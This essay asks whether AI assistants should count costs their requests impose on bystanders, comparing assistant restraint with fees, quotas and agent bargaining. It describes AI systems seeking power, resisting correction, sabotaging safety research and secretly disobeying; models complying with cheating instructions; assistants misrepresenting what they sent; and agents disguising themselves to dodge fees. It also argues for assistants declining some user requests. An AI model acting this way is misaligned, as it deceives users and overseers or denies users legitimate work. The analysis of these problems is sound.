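OpenAI has a related worry. The 2026 Spec, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model which privately decides what people really want, or what future society should choose, replaces their judgement with its own. Mowshowitz leans towards Davidson and MacAskill's view. OpenAI's revision dropped a section that told the model to love humanity because OpenAI saw it as guidance on style. Mowshowitz would have given that section a higher rank instead.

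#### Power and obedience

Another objection is that an AI system with the goal of improving the world might try to take control of it. More power usually makes a goal easier to reach, whatever the goal is, so a sufficiently capable system with broad goals has a reason to seek power and resist correction.

Forethought's main answer to the objection is to train virtues, rules and simple habits instead of goals. For example, a self-driving car that aimed to minimize traffic delay would have a reason to exaggerate journey times so that people stayed at home, while one that only followed the rule "don't open a gap when cars are close behind" would not. Davidson and MacAskill accept that the objection still partly applies, because a rule such as "mention cheap ways to help society" refers to a good outcome, and a model might come to pursue that outcome for its own sake.

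They suggest further precautions. A tendency could become active only in situations that call for it, so that copies of a model working on different tasks would have different motives and find it harder to conspire. Developers could also rank it below honesty, obedience to the law and acceptance of human control, or avoid training the model to pursue social benefits over long periods. Alternatively, they could put the tendency in the written instructions a model receives before a conversation, where it is easy to inspect and remove.

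Most of these precautions give up some of the benefit. A car with a rule about following distance might do nothing useful at a flooded underpass, where a car that cared about the other drivers would think to warn them. Davidson and MacAskill don't say exactly how much benefit to give up, but they expect these limited habits to do a lot of good while adding little risk. For the assistants in this dispute, the trade seems worthwhile, because keeping a following distance or limiting visits to a website doesn't require grand aims.

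The risk is greatest inside AI companies, where models help build their successors and could sabotage them. Davidson and MacAskill therefore suggest that companies might use simply obedient models for some internal work and release models that act as good citizens to the public. If a company can't maintain two characters, it could start with obedient models and add the good-citizen tendencies once it knows how to do that safely.

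They also concede that good intentions make a model's misbehaviour harder to diagnose. A developer who catches an obedient model sabotaging safety research knows that something has gone badly wrong, but a model with public-spirited tendencies may have sincerely believed that the research was dangerous. They propose ranking those tendencies below firm bans on sabotage and deception, so that a model that secretly disobeys is at fault whatever its motive.

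Giving a reason also suits an ordinary car. If the car doesn't slow down when asked and gives no reason, the passenger can't tell whether it is avoiding a delay for the drivers behind or has misheard her. If it tells her that it isn't slowing down because of the queue behind it, she can argue with it, complain to the manufacturer or buy a different car next time.

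## Should the assistant count the cost?

A car that keeps its distance for the sake of the drivers behind is counting a cost that its passenger wouldn't bear. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Some requests cost other people more than they are worth to the user.
2. The assistant can tell well enough which requests these are.
3. No charge, rule or agreement already accounts for the cost.
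4. If the assistant holds back, the total cost falls.

If all four hold for a request, the assistant should count the cost when it decides how to respond. It can do this without refusing. The car, for example, might only mention the queue. The argument also assumes that losses to bystanders give an assistant some reason to act, which only a purely loyal assistant would deny. The argument has to be assessed separately for each kind of request, since it might succeed for a look at a crash and fail for a job application.

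Some requests clearly harm others more than they benefit anyone. A look worth $4 does not justify the $11 of delay that a two-second gap causes in a long queue. Dollar figures can mislead, since richer people will pay more for the same pleasure. But even without a careful comparison, it is clear that most of the worthless reports curl received in 2025 burdened its maintainers far more than they helped anyone.

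### What the assistant can know

A car's sensors can't show how long the queue behind it will last. If a lane lets through 2,000 cars an hour and an hour of a driver's time is worth $20, each further minute of queue adds about 37 cents to the cost of a two-second gap. A look worth $4 therefore costs more than that if the queue will last longer than about 11 minutes. The car only needs a good idea of whether it will. Traffic data could often show this at the start of the rush hour, but not when a tow truck might clear the wreck at any moment.

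The value of the look to the passenger is harder to find out. The car can ask her, but she loses nothing by exaggerating, so she has every reason to say that it matters a great deal.

Guessing wrong about why a passenger wants to look can be expensive. Suppose 100 passengers each ask their car for a gap so they can look, and each gap would cost other drivers $11. Most are sightseers who would pay $4, but some think they recognize a relative's car and would pay $50. Refusing a sightseer saves $7 overall, while refusing a worried relative loses $39. A car that refuses everyone does more good than harm only if fewer than about 15 of the 100 are worried relatives. It would do better to ask passengers why they want to look, since I suspect few sightseers would lie about it.

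An assistant knows much more about its own methods than about how much a user values an answer. It can tell that it is about to open three hundred web pages, and it may see a way to get the same answer from twelve. The user gets the answer either way, so the assistant doesn't have to estimate its value to her.

### Costs the user has already paid for

Suppose slowing down for the look costs the other drivers $11 in delay, and a road authority charges the passenger exactly that amount. If the look is worth $15 to her, the car should slow down, because she gains more than the other drivers lose. A loyal car compares the $15 with the $11 charge and slows down. A considerate car that gives bystanders' losses half weight might add $5.50 to the charge, get $16.50, and refuse. It would then have counted part of the delay twice and lost a net gain of $4.

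The car can avoid this by counting only what the charge leaves out. Daube and Ulph (2014), in *Moral Behaviour, Altruism and Environmental Policy*, give a rule with this property. In their model, people decide how much of a polluting good to buy. Each person works out how much better off everyone would be if they all cut back as she does, and balances this against what cutting back would cost her. Beyond the good's ordinary price, she treats one more unit as costing

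k × d + (1 − k) × t,

where d is the damage the unit does to everyone, t is the tax on it, and k runs from 0 for a selfish person to 1 for a fully moral one. When the tax equals the damage, the formula gives d whatever k is, so moral people buy exactly as much as selfish ones. When the tax is too low, their restraint makes up part of the shortfall.

With d at $11 and k at one half, the two ways of counting give these results:

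| Charge | Charge plus half the damage | Daube and Ulph's rule |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| $5.50 | $11.00 | $8.25 |
| $11 | $16.50 | $11.00 |

If a road authority knew that every car would add half the damage, it could lower the charge to $5.50, and simple addition would give the right answer. Daube and Ulph cite a 1997 paper by Johansson that reached a similar result. In that paper, the best tax falls as people give others' welfare more weight, and reaches zero when they weigh everyone equally. But a real road carries cars from several companies, and some will give the damage more weight than others. Under Daube and Ulph's rule, the right charge is $11 for all of them, so the authority doesn't need to know how much weight each one gives it.

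Few of the disputed requests come with a charge that matches the cost they impose on bystanders. New York's toll covers entering the zone, not slowing down inside it, and users pay nothing towards the museum's hosting bill. An assistant shouldn't assume a user has covered a cost just because they have paid for something related.

An assistant should also consider whether a rule, or the lack of one, reflects a decision about the cost to bystanders. If a website allows each visitor one page a second, its owner has decided how much load to accept, and an assistant that stays within the limit has little reason to hold back further. Traffic law has no rule about two-second gaps in a slow queue, but that is much weaker evidence of a decision, because lawmakers probably never imagined a passenger asking for one.

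### Whether holding back reduces the total

When one person holds back, someone else may take the space. Suppose that on the road where 1,000 drivers each need 20 minutes, their assistants persuade 100 of them to stay at home. The trip drops to 19 minutes, which attracts about 33 people who weren't willing to spend 20, and then settles at 19 minutes and 20 seconds. Newcomers have taken a third of the freed space, but the 900 remaining drivers still save a total of 600 minutes.

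Whether this is an improvement depends on which 100 drivers stay at home. Those who cared least about the trip would give up only about 100 minutes' worth of benefit, while the keenest would give up about 1,900 minutes' worth, more than three times what the others save. Considerate people don't necessarily have the least important trips, so an assistant that held back without regard to its user's needs could give her place to someone who hardly wanted it.

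In *Pricing externalities and moral behavior* (2020), Ockenfels, Werner and Edenhofer found both problems in an experiment at the University of Cologne. Students acted as producers in markets of ten, and each could buy one permit, worth between 3 and 12 euros to her. The researchers cancelled a European emission permit only for each one left unsold, so each purchase led to a real ton of carbon dioxide emissions. Other students set either a fixed price or a cap on the number of permits, which producers then bid for. About 40 to 50 per cent of producers refused to buy at all.

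The researchers combined these choices in simulated markets. With a fixed price, the markets avoided about 9 of the 10 possible tons, or a little over 8 when the instructions called the price a fine. With a cap, they avoided only 7, because refusals lowered the auction price and other producers bought the permits instead. Under the cap, producers with little to gain also often bought permits, while some with more to gain stayed out on principle. Herweg and Schmidt (2022), in *How to Regulate Carbon Emissions with Climate-Conscious Consumers*, similarly conclude that a carbon tax complements voluntary efforts, while a cap with tradable permits discourages them.

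The gap beside the crash is an easier case, because nobody is waiting to take it. If the car keeps its distance, the cars behind get past sooner, and no other passenger has a new reason to ask for a gap. A tribunal falls in between. When a user drops a hopeless complaint, the staff move on to the next one and work the same hours, but the people in line wait less. When nobody else takes up a resource, too much restraint wastes capacity, as happened when groups of cautious agents left a working server idle.

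The user may also get what she wants by doing it herself or switching to another assistant. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a market in which people choose between a moral AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one. These people then meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by taking advantage of the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. Some people are selfish, while others will cooperate if they expect the same in return. A moral AI is useful to cooperators because strangers can see that its user won't cheat them.

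Selfish people can see this too, and they exploit the moral AI's users. Ao and Wu assume that people who earn more become more common over time, so cooperators dwindle until nobody wants the moral AI. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained, everyone may end up adopting the moral one instead.

Drivers can't refuse to share a motorway with inconsiderate cars, and the people behind a considerate car can't reward its passenger. She therefore gets none of the benefit that makes the moral AI attractive in the model. People would buy a considerate car only if they wanted to treat others well or liked the car for other reasons.

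### What people say they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about a much graver choice in six online surveys. In one, 76 per cent of respondents said it would be more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People were happy for others to own such cars but less keen to buy one themselves. When they imagined travelling with a relative, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect them.

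They also disliked the idea of the government imposing the self-sacrificing design. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a rule meant to save lives could cause more deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars, which crash more often.

Later surveys only partly agree. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022). In Britain, 55 per cent thought all cars should save the most lives, and 46 per cent would choose that design for themselves. In Japan, the most popular design was a car that always saves pedestrians, which 55 per cent wanted for everyone and 57 per cent for themselves. The gap between what people wanted for everyone and what they wanted for themselves was therefore small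 in Britain and absent in Japan.

It reappeared when respondents imagined a young relative who would often ride in the car. The share who would buy a car that protects its occupants rose from 23 to 57 per cent in Britain and from 16 to 40 per cent in Japan. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes a Chinese survey by Liu and Liu, which also found that people would pay more for a protective car.

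Takaguchi and colleagues also found that requiring a single design could put buyers off, as Bonnefon and colleagues had warned. Before hearing about the designs, 74 per cent of the British respondents and 82 per cent of the Japanese thought they would probably buy a driverless car. If every car had to have the same design, the most popular one in each country would attract only 47 per cent of the British and 60 per cent of the Japanese. Being reminded that cars can kill doesn't seem to explain this drop, because 77 and 79 per cent would still buy at least one of the three designs.

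All these survey answers are about hypothetical purchases and deadly crashes. Someone who won't buy a car that might kill her daughter may not mind one that won't slow down so she can look at something, so the surveys probably overestimate how many customers would reject a car designed with bystanders in mind.

### What drivers do when advised to take a slower route

The stakes in route advice are closer to a delay in traffic. In early 2017, an app sent 28 volunteer commuters in the Dutch city of Enschede advice before they set off for work. On two mornings a week it recommended a slower route, to ease congestion for everyone. Drivers took the slower route 31 per cent of the time, though people in a similar online survey had said they would do so 57 per cent of the time. Some of those detours had nothing to do with the advice, since drivers also left their usual route 12 per cent of the time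 when the app recommended staying on it.

Some drivers in Enschede said they refused the detour because they saw no heavy traffic on their usual route, and others because they doubted that one car would matter. None said it was because they were unwilling to help, so the advice might have worked better if it had come with evidence that the detour would help.

Drivers are also less willing to take longer detours, and Vosough and Roncoli (2024) cite eight earlier papers for this finding. The wording of the message matters too. In *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, a survey based on a real road network, openly advising drivers to take a route that relieved congestion worked better than only giving them the information. But in the online survey linked to the Enschede trial, a bare recommendation persuaded fewer people than messages with more information, such as travel times.

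### What people ask of machines

People may impose more costs on others when a machine does the work. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each roll, about 75 per cent told it to be honest. When they could set a dial anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

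The researchers also passed written instructions to human and AI agents. People carried out only 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. The lower figure came from a task in which cheating meant underpaying a tax that went to the Red Cross, so somebody else bore the cost. The models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, and current assistants may behave quite differently.

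Cheating is wrong in a way that sending sixty honest complaints isn't, so these rates don't carry over to lawful requests. But a human agent's reluctance may protect other people here too. A secretary asked to post sixty letters might suggest sending one, and a machine that simply complies removes that check. The result with the dial also gives reason to be wary of vague goals. A user who tells her assistant to make sure the council listens may get a flood of messages that she would have been embarrassed to ask for outright.

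General appeals to good behaviour did little to stop the three newer models from cheating on the die rolls. The most effective message was a statement at the end of the user's instructions that misreporting the rolls wasn't permitted. A developer who wants assistants to avoid burdening tribunals may likewise need to write a rule about complaints, because a general request for consideration could have little effect.

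Other evidence is more encouraging. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating can make people more cooperative when a group has to act together to avoid a shared loss. But it also cites an experiment in which people choosing a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least. The effect of delegating to an assistant may depend largely on whether users choose it for its generosity or for what it gets them.

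### One setting for everyone

If considerate assistants lose customers to loyal ones, a government could require all assistants to behave the same way. Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 for a mandatory setting in self-driving cars, which might have to choose whom to save in a crash. They argued that if owners choose their own settings, each will protect herself and everyone will be less safe, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so a mandatory setting would be in the owners' own interest.

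The argument also applies to looking at crashes, much like Schelling's case for a rule against slowing down. Suppose 1,000 cars are waiting in a lane and each will open a two-second gap when it reaches the wreck. The gaps ahead of the average passenger delay her by nearly 17 minutes, which costs her about $5.60, while the look is worth $4 to her. Only the first 360 or so passengers gain overall, and on average passengers would do better under a rule against gaps.

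Defenders of personal autonomy reply that people should decide for themselves how their cars handle such questions. Takaguchi and colleagues favour a personal setting, partly because it respects people's differing values and partly because more people would then buy safer cars. They mention that regulation could start with personal settings and introduce a compulsory one when few human drivers remain.

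Autonomy is a strong reason to let people choose their own risks, but here the owner's setting also affects pedestrians and the drivers behind, who had no say in it. The argument about sales is also weaker when the stakes are small, because I doubt many people would reject a car because it won't open gaps beside a wreck. A better objection is that a mandatory setting might be too crude. A rule against all gaps would also stop the passenger who fears for her brother, and a rule with exceptions would have to rely on what passengers say. A company that wrote the rule for its own cars would also gain some influence over everyone else's values.

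*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both positions and argues that cars should have no ethics settings. That may be possible for rare crashes, which a manufacturer could treat purely as a braking problem. It is harder for ordinary requests, because when a passenger asks the car to slow down, it must either do so or not.

### From a cheaper method to a refusal

Suppose a commuter has caught 60 late buses this year and asks her assistant to send the transport regulator a separate complaint about each. If each complaint takes half an hour to read, the staff will spend 30 hours on them while other people wait for replies. The assistant has the same range of responses as the car beside the crash, and it needs less evidence to justify the milder ones.

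The mildest way to take bystanders into account is to choose whichever of two equally good methods burdens them less. If the commuter had only asked for help complaining about her late buses, the assistant could have listed them all in a table in one complaint, which might take an hour to read. If the passenger has only asked to see the crash, the car can keep its distance and tell her which window to look through. Neither user loses anything, so the assistant doesn't need to know how much the request is worth to her or whether other people will use up what she saves.

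Google has tested this method on a large scale. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe a six-month trial in ten American cities, in which Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road per city when another route took a similar time. The trial changed the recommended route for fewer than 2 per cent of trips. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the congested stretches and by 0.35 per cent across all the affected roads, including those that took the diverted traffic. That saves about four seconds on a 20-minute trip, and drivers who didn't use the app benefited too. The new routing ran on alternate days, so the trial couldn't show whether faster roads would eventually attract more traffic.

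When the user has chosen the method herself, the assistant can mention how it will affect other people. The car might say that slowing down will hold up a long queue, and the commuter's assistant might say that 60 complaints could take the regulator's staff about 30 hours. This helps if the user hadn't thought of it, and it leaves the decision with her. But a passenger will soon stop listening if the car constantly mentions other drivers, so it should only warn her about delays she might care about.

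The assistant can also suggest another time or method. The car could offer to slow down only when the lane behind it is clear. The commuter's assistant could recommend the single complaint, and might add that one table listing 60 late buses is more convincing than 60 separate letters. Judging by the Dutch survey of route advice, an assistant should give the facts along with its recommendation. Repeating the recommendation after the user has said no would be nagging.

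Asking for a reason gives the assistant information it lacks, but it also makes the user explain herself. A passenger may not want to discuss her brother with a car. The wreck will also soon be out of sight, so the car should ask well before reaching it.

The commuter might answer that the regulator investigates whichever routes get the most complaints. Separate complaints would then help her, but partly by pushing other people's routes down the list, much as one person's extra job applications reduce other people's chances. The assistant can fairly point this out, but it can't easily tell whether her route deserves more attention than the others.

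The assistant should decline only when it has some confidence that all four premises hold. I think they do when the lane is full, the queue will clearly last, and the passenger says she is just curious. The delay is then predictable, no charge covers it, and nobody else will take the gap. She can still look as the car goes by, so she would lose only a few extra seconds of view.

The case for refusing the commuter is much weaker. She has a real grievance, her assistant can't see the regulator's workload, and another assistant would probably send the complaints anyway. Her assistant could write all 60 and leave her to send them, which would restore a little of the effort that used to discourage people from complaining in bulk. It shouldn't send one and let her believe it sent 60. That would save the staff 29 hours, but she wouldn't know her assistant had made a decision she could dispute.

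## Charges, limits and bargaining outside the assistant

The regulator could charge for each complaint or accept only a few from each person, rather than rely on the commuter's assistant to spare its staff 60 separate complaints. In other cases, the people affected might bargain with the user, perhaps through assistants of their own. All these arrangements let the assistant serve its user loyally, because something outside it limits the burden on bystanders.

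### Fees and deposits

A fee can limit how much people post, as the effort of writing used to. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in markets, that social media sites may have to charge for each post to avoid a flood of low-quality ones.

Suppose the regulator charges $15 per complaint, which is what it pays to have someone read an ordinary one. Sending 60 complaints would cost the commuter $900, so even a purely loyal assistant would advise her to put all the late buses in one. Her fee would cover only half the cost of reading that longer complaint, but the charge would still spare the staff most of the work.

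The main weakness of a fee is that it puts off people who are short of money, whether or not they have a good case. A refundable deposit partly avoids this. If the regulator takes $60 and returns it when a complaint proves justified, someone with a 90 per cent chance of a refund expects to lose $6, while someone with a 10 per cent chance expects to lose $54. The deposit would also give users a reason to want an assistant that is honest about weak cases, because false optimism would cost them money.

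But both people need $60 up front, and a regulator that keeps the lost deposits gains by rejecting complaints. A deposit also charges nothing for good submissions, however long they take to read. At curl, a deposit might have stopped the worthless reports of 2025, but it would have done little about the valid reports that overwhelmed the maintainers a year later.

### Paying to open a page

Websites can charge an assistant a tiny sum without troubling its user. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system that uses a little-used web error code, 402 ("Payment Required"). When a crawler requests a page, the site replies with this code and a price. The crawler can then repeat its request and agree to pay. It can also state a maximum price in its first request, and if the site's price is no higher, it gets the page and pays the site's price. Crawlers sign their requests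 cryptographically so that nobody else can run up their bills. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site.

Shahidi and colleagues see Pigou's reasoning in this system, since whoever adds to a site's traffic pays the resulting cost. The match is loose, because the site's owner chooses the price and may be trying to earn money from the content. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) assumes a typical price of about 2 cents per article, for lack of data on what AI companies would pay. The small museum's extra hosting cost was half a cent per request, so a 2-cent charge would be four times the amount needed to cover it. But a hotel would probably let assistants in free because it wants guests.

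Cloudflare has since moved towards charging for the value of content. *Making AI search smarter* (Conroy, 2026) points out that an AI company might crawl one page once and cite it in thousands of answers, and crawl another repeatedly without ever using it. Under the newer scheme, Pay Per Use, AI companies report when they use publishers' work and pay accordingly. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a beta version on September 30. This may be fairer to writers, but it makes a poor congestion charge, because an assistant that opened three hundred pages and used three might owe money for only those three.

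Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway, which charges agents for each request, is closer to a congestion charge. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) reports that it was in a closed beta by October. Payments go through x402, an open system for payments between machines. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that x402 has handled about $15 million in 109.6 million transactions since May 2025, or roughly 14 cents each. These figures show that machines can make many small payments, but not how much of the money went to websites for their pages.

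Publishers still seem to earn most of their AI income from individually negotiated deals. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, 2026) counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but gives no figure for pay-per-crawl income. Scott Messer, a publishing consultant, told Digiday that all publishers favour content marketplaces but that these "mean nothing until there's real revenue".

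The main weakness of charging for pages is that a program can avoid the charge by posing as a person. Digiday reports that many scrapers, programs that copy web pages, look just like human visitors. Charges can also keep out people site owners might have wanted to help. Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief* (2025) warns that charges could block researchers, educators and nonprofits, and give the companies that run the payment systems too much power over the web.

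### A budget instead of a moral judgement

Where a charge exists, an assistant can use its user's budget to decide how much of a resource to use. Suppose a user wants the cheapest hotel room that allows dogs, each hotel's page costs 2 cents to open, and prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $200. After the assistant has opened n pages, the lowest price it can expect to have found, in dollars, is

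100 + 100/(n + 1),

so one more page saves the user an average of

100/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

The twelfth page is worth 64 cents to her, the seventieth just over 2 cents and the seventy-first just under that. The assistant therefore stops after 70 pages, having spent $1.40. If the pages were free, it might open all 300. The other 230 pages would save her about $1.08 more, but opening them would cost $4.60.

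The assistant can do this without knowing anything about the hotels' servers or deciding how much their owners' interests matter. It compares a price with a benefit to its user, as it would when choosing between train tickets. If the price already matches the cost to others, the assistant would count that cost twice by adding its own penalty.

The charge works well only if it is close to the real cost of a visit. If each visit costs a hotel half a cent, the assistant should open 140 pages, but the 2-cent charge makes it stop halfway.

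### Limits on use

A rate limit restricts how quickly someone can use a resource, and a quota restricts how much they can use in total. For example, if assistants send forty job applications for each user, a job site could set a quota of ten. Employers would have a quarter as many applications to read, and just as many people would get jobs. Assistants would also have to pick the ten jobs that suit their users best, so an application would again be a sign of real interest.

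A quota gives rich and poor applicants the same allowance, but it ignores differences in need. Someone with unusual skills or a long gap in her career may need forty applications to get one interview. A quota of ten would prevent her from sending the other thirty, while a charge would let her pay to send them if they were worth it to her.

The limit's fairness also depends on whom it applies to. If a website allowed each AI company one request a second, users of a popular assistant would have to wait for each other, while the only user of an obscure one would have the whole allowance. A limit on each person would be fairer, but the site would need to know which requests came from the same person.

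#### Proving that an agent has a person behind it

Shahidi and colleagues warn about Sybil attacks, in which one person or organization pretends to be many. Requiring an account doesn't prevent these attacks, because someone who loses one account can open another, as people did at curl. A person can also log in herself and then let her agent take over the session.

Proof of personhood is a way to show that each account belongs to a different human. The World Foundation, for example, scans people's irises to register each person once, and gives them an app that can prove they are unique. Shahidi and colleagues think such systems can protect privacy but would need mass adoption to make much difference.

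How much privacy users lose depends on the design. A user can't replace her iris the way she would replace a stolen password. Even if a site never learns her name, it has to recognize her each time to enforce a quota, so it can link all her complaints to each other.

*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a system to limit what websites learn about users. The company that confirms a user's identity would give her a separate pseudonym for each site. A newspaper could tell that an assistant belonged to one of its subscribers without knowing which one, and couldn't match her pseudonym with those she used elsewhere. But because the company would issue each pseudonym for a particular site, it could keep a list of the sites to which she sent her assistant. That might deter someone from using her assistant to complain about her employer.

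Proof of personhood also can't show whether the person cares about the request. People who don't need their ten applications could sell them to people who want fifty.

### Coase's cattle

Coase (1960) argues in *The Problem of Social Cost* that when one person's activity harms another, the harm is reciprocal, because stopping the first person would harm her. He says the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm rather than just to stop the first person.

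His main example is a herd of cattle that strays onto a neighbour's land and tramples the crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth. Suppose it would earn its owner $2 before he paid for any damage. If the law makes him pay, he won't keep it. If not, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give it up, and both gain. Now suppose the steer would earn $5. The owner keeps it either way, because $5 is more than he would have to pay for the damage and more than the farmer would offer him. The law affects how much money each of them ends up with, but not the size of the herd.

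The same reasoning applies to a passenger who would pay $4 to slow down and look at a crash, when doing so would cost the drivers behind her $11 in total. If they have a right to an unobstructed lane, she would have to pay them $11, so she doesn't look. If she has a right to slow down, they could each pay half a cent, $5 in total, for her not to, and she still doesn't look. A passenger who fears for her brother and would pay $50 slows down in both cases.

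Coase assumed at first that bargaining costs nothing, then called this "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, agree on terms, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If this costs more than the deal is worth, they won't make one, and the legal rights they started with determine what happens. For problems that affect many people, such as smoke, Coase thought government regulation might work better than private bargains, though sometimes doing nothing costs least.

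A deal that stopped the $4 look would save $7 overall, or less than a cent for each of the thousand drivers, so no human driver would spend even a minute arranging it.

### Letting agents bargain

AI agents might make such small deals worthwhile. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier (2025) describes a future in which everyone has an agent that negotiates constantly with other agents based on what its user cares about. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

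In one of Krier's examples, the parent of a child with asthma has an agent that asks a high price for letting diesel trucks use their street. A delivery truck's agent sees the price and either pays the family and their neighbours or picks another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the way. Krier contrasts this with a London scheme that closed neighbourhood streets to through traffic at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. With bargaining agents, a taxi could pay to cut through.

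Krier wants each agent to be its user's "tireless, personal advocate" within the law and the provider's terms. The truck's agent does not need to care about the child, because the price gives it a reason to stay away.

Shahidi and colleagues agree that agents could make it much easier to find people, negotiate with them and check that they keep their promises. An agent doesn't get tired or impatient, so it can carry on many negotiations at once and start them months early. But easier communication also lets agents flood employers with applications, which makes good candidates harder to find. Agents could therefore help a thousand drivers agree on a price for a gap, but they also create many of the burdens that people would need to bargain over.

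### Could the passenger pay the thousand cars behind her?

Suppose the passenger who fears for her brother is willing to pay $50 for the gap. Paying each of the thousand drivers 1.1 cents, or $11 in all, would compensate them for the delay. She would still be $39 better off, and nobody would be worse off.

Her car can't negotiate with all the drivers, because many haven't joined the queue yet. A road operator could instead charge her account 1.1 cents for each car that goes past before the queue clears, then pass the money on to the drivers. Nobody would need to predict how long the queue will last, but she would have to accept an uncertain bill. The drivers would have no chance to refuse or ask for more, so this would be a congestion charge with a refund.

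#### Hold-outs

If every driver did have to agree, any of them could hold out for most of the $39. Krier suggests that people in this position pool their agents. Each would privately state the least she would accept, and the software would turn the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that exaggerating wouldn't help them, because it might prevent a deal and everyone would receive the same amount anyway.

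Whether he is right depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose it adds up the thousand answers and divides the payment equally. A driver who asks for an extra $10 then raises everyone's payment by a cent, including his own. If each driver asks for just 4 cents too much, the total rises from $11 to $51 and the passenger won't pay it. An equal share of about a cent also doesn't compensate a driver who is about to miss a train.

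#### False claims

A driver's agent might also claim that the driver is rushing to an operation when he is going to buy a sofa. Krier proposes to discourage absurd claims by taxing people on the value they state. A homeowner who says she would need $10 million to accept a new building next door would pay tax on that figure. This could work for houses, which people own for years. It suits traffic less well, because how much a driver minds a delay can change from one morning to the next.

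False claims would be an even bigger problem if passengers had the right to slow down. Drivers would then have to pay them not to, and a passenger who was reading her phone could pretend she wanted to look. Coase saw that a cattle owner might enlarge his herd just to be paid for reducing it, but thought this wouldn't affect its final size. On a motorway, a new passenger could make such a demand every two seconds. Nobody can measure a passenger's curiosity the way sensors can measure a gap, which is a good reason to give the right to the drivers behind.

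#### Wealth and the starting point

Krier accepts that someone must decide who initially holds each right. He calls this a constitutional choice and would begin with existing law, leaving any changes to democratic politics. But existing law is often unclear about very small harms. Drivers generally can't claim compensation for lost time, so the passenger has something close to a right to open a short gap, though no legislature chose to give her one.

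Poor people also sell their rights for less. Krier gives the example of a farmer who lets a factory pollute his land because he needs the cash. The delivery truck in his other example would tend to take the streets whose residents asked for the least money, including some whose children have asthma too.

He proposes giving poorer people free basic agents or giving everyone credits to spend. He also proposes settling some community questions by equal votes instead of payments. A free agent would help a poor family state its price, but that price would still be low if the family needed the money. A reader's comment on the Cosmos Institute site, which published the essay, objected that richer people would have better agents. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power its user pays for, although they expect the advantage of paying more to level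 off.

### How these compare with restraint

| | Charge | Limit | Bargaining | Restraint by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs to know what | Whoever sets the charge needs to know the cost of one more use, and the user needs to know what it is worth to her | The owner needs to know how much use the resource can bear, and often who each user is | Each person needs to know her own gain or loss | The assistant needs to estimate the user's benefit and the cost to others |
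| Who decides | The user, once someone has set the charge | The owner or a public authority | The people affected, through their agents | The assistant, under rules its developer chose |
| Who pays | The user | Nobody pays money, but some users go without | Whoever wants something that others have a right to refuse | The user, by giving something up |
| What happens when some people do not take part | They use the resource free unless the owner can block them | They may take more than their share | The deal may fail, or their losses may go uncounted | The others' restraint still helps, unless someone else takes the space |

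Charges require the least knowledge on the user's side. When a fair price exists, an assistant can look it up instantly instead of guessing the cost to bystanders. But someone has to own or govern the resource before anyone can set a charge or a limit. The museum can charge for its pages, and a job site can cap applications. Nobody yet charges for a two-second gap beside a crash, and to do so a road authority would need every car to report its movements.

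The arrangements also work differently when only some people take part. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 drivers behind the passenger have bargaining agents. Those agents would ask her for $2.22 in total, so a look worth $4 to her would seem worth buying, even though the gap costs the 1,000 drivers $11 in total. A road authority could still charge her the full $11, even if none of the other drivers had an agent. Restraint also works when only some cars adopt it, because each gap a car doesn't open saves time for the drivers behind it.

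A website has less power than a road authority because it may not be able to identify its visitors. Chowdhury accepts that his system can't force a program to identify itself and can only offer something in return, such as access to paid pages. The system also can't verify an agent's stated reason for visiting. This matters if sites start charging agents less for explaining their visits, a possibility Cloudflare's chief executive raises in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026).

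Charges, limits and bargains therefore all depend partly on how the assistant behaves. Wherever the law allowed it, an assistant that acted only to save its user money would disguise itself to avoid a fee, open a second account to get round a quota, or invent an urgent appointment to raise the user's compensation. When a fee accounts for the burden on bystanders, the assistant doesn't have to weigh a stranger's time against its user's, but it still has to identify itself honestly and pay.
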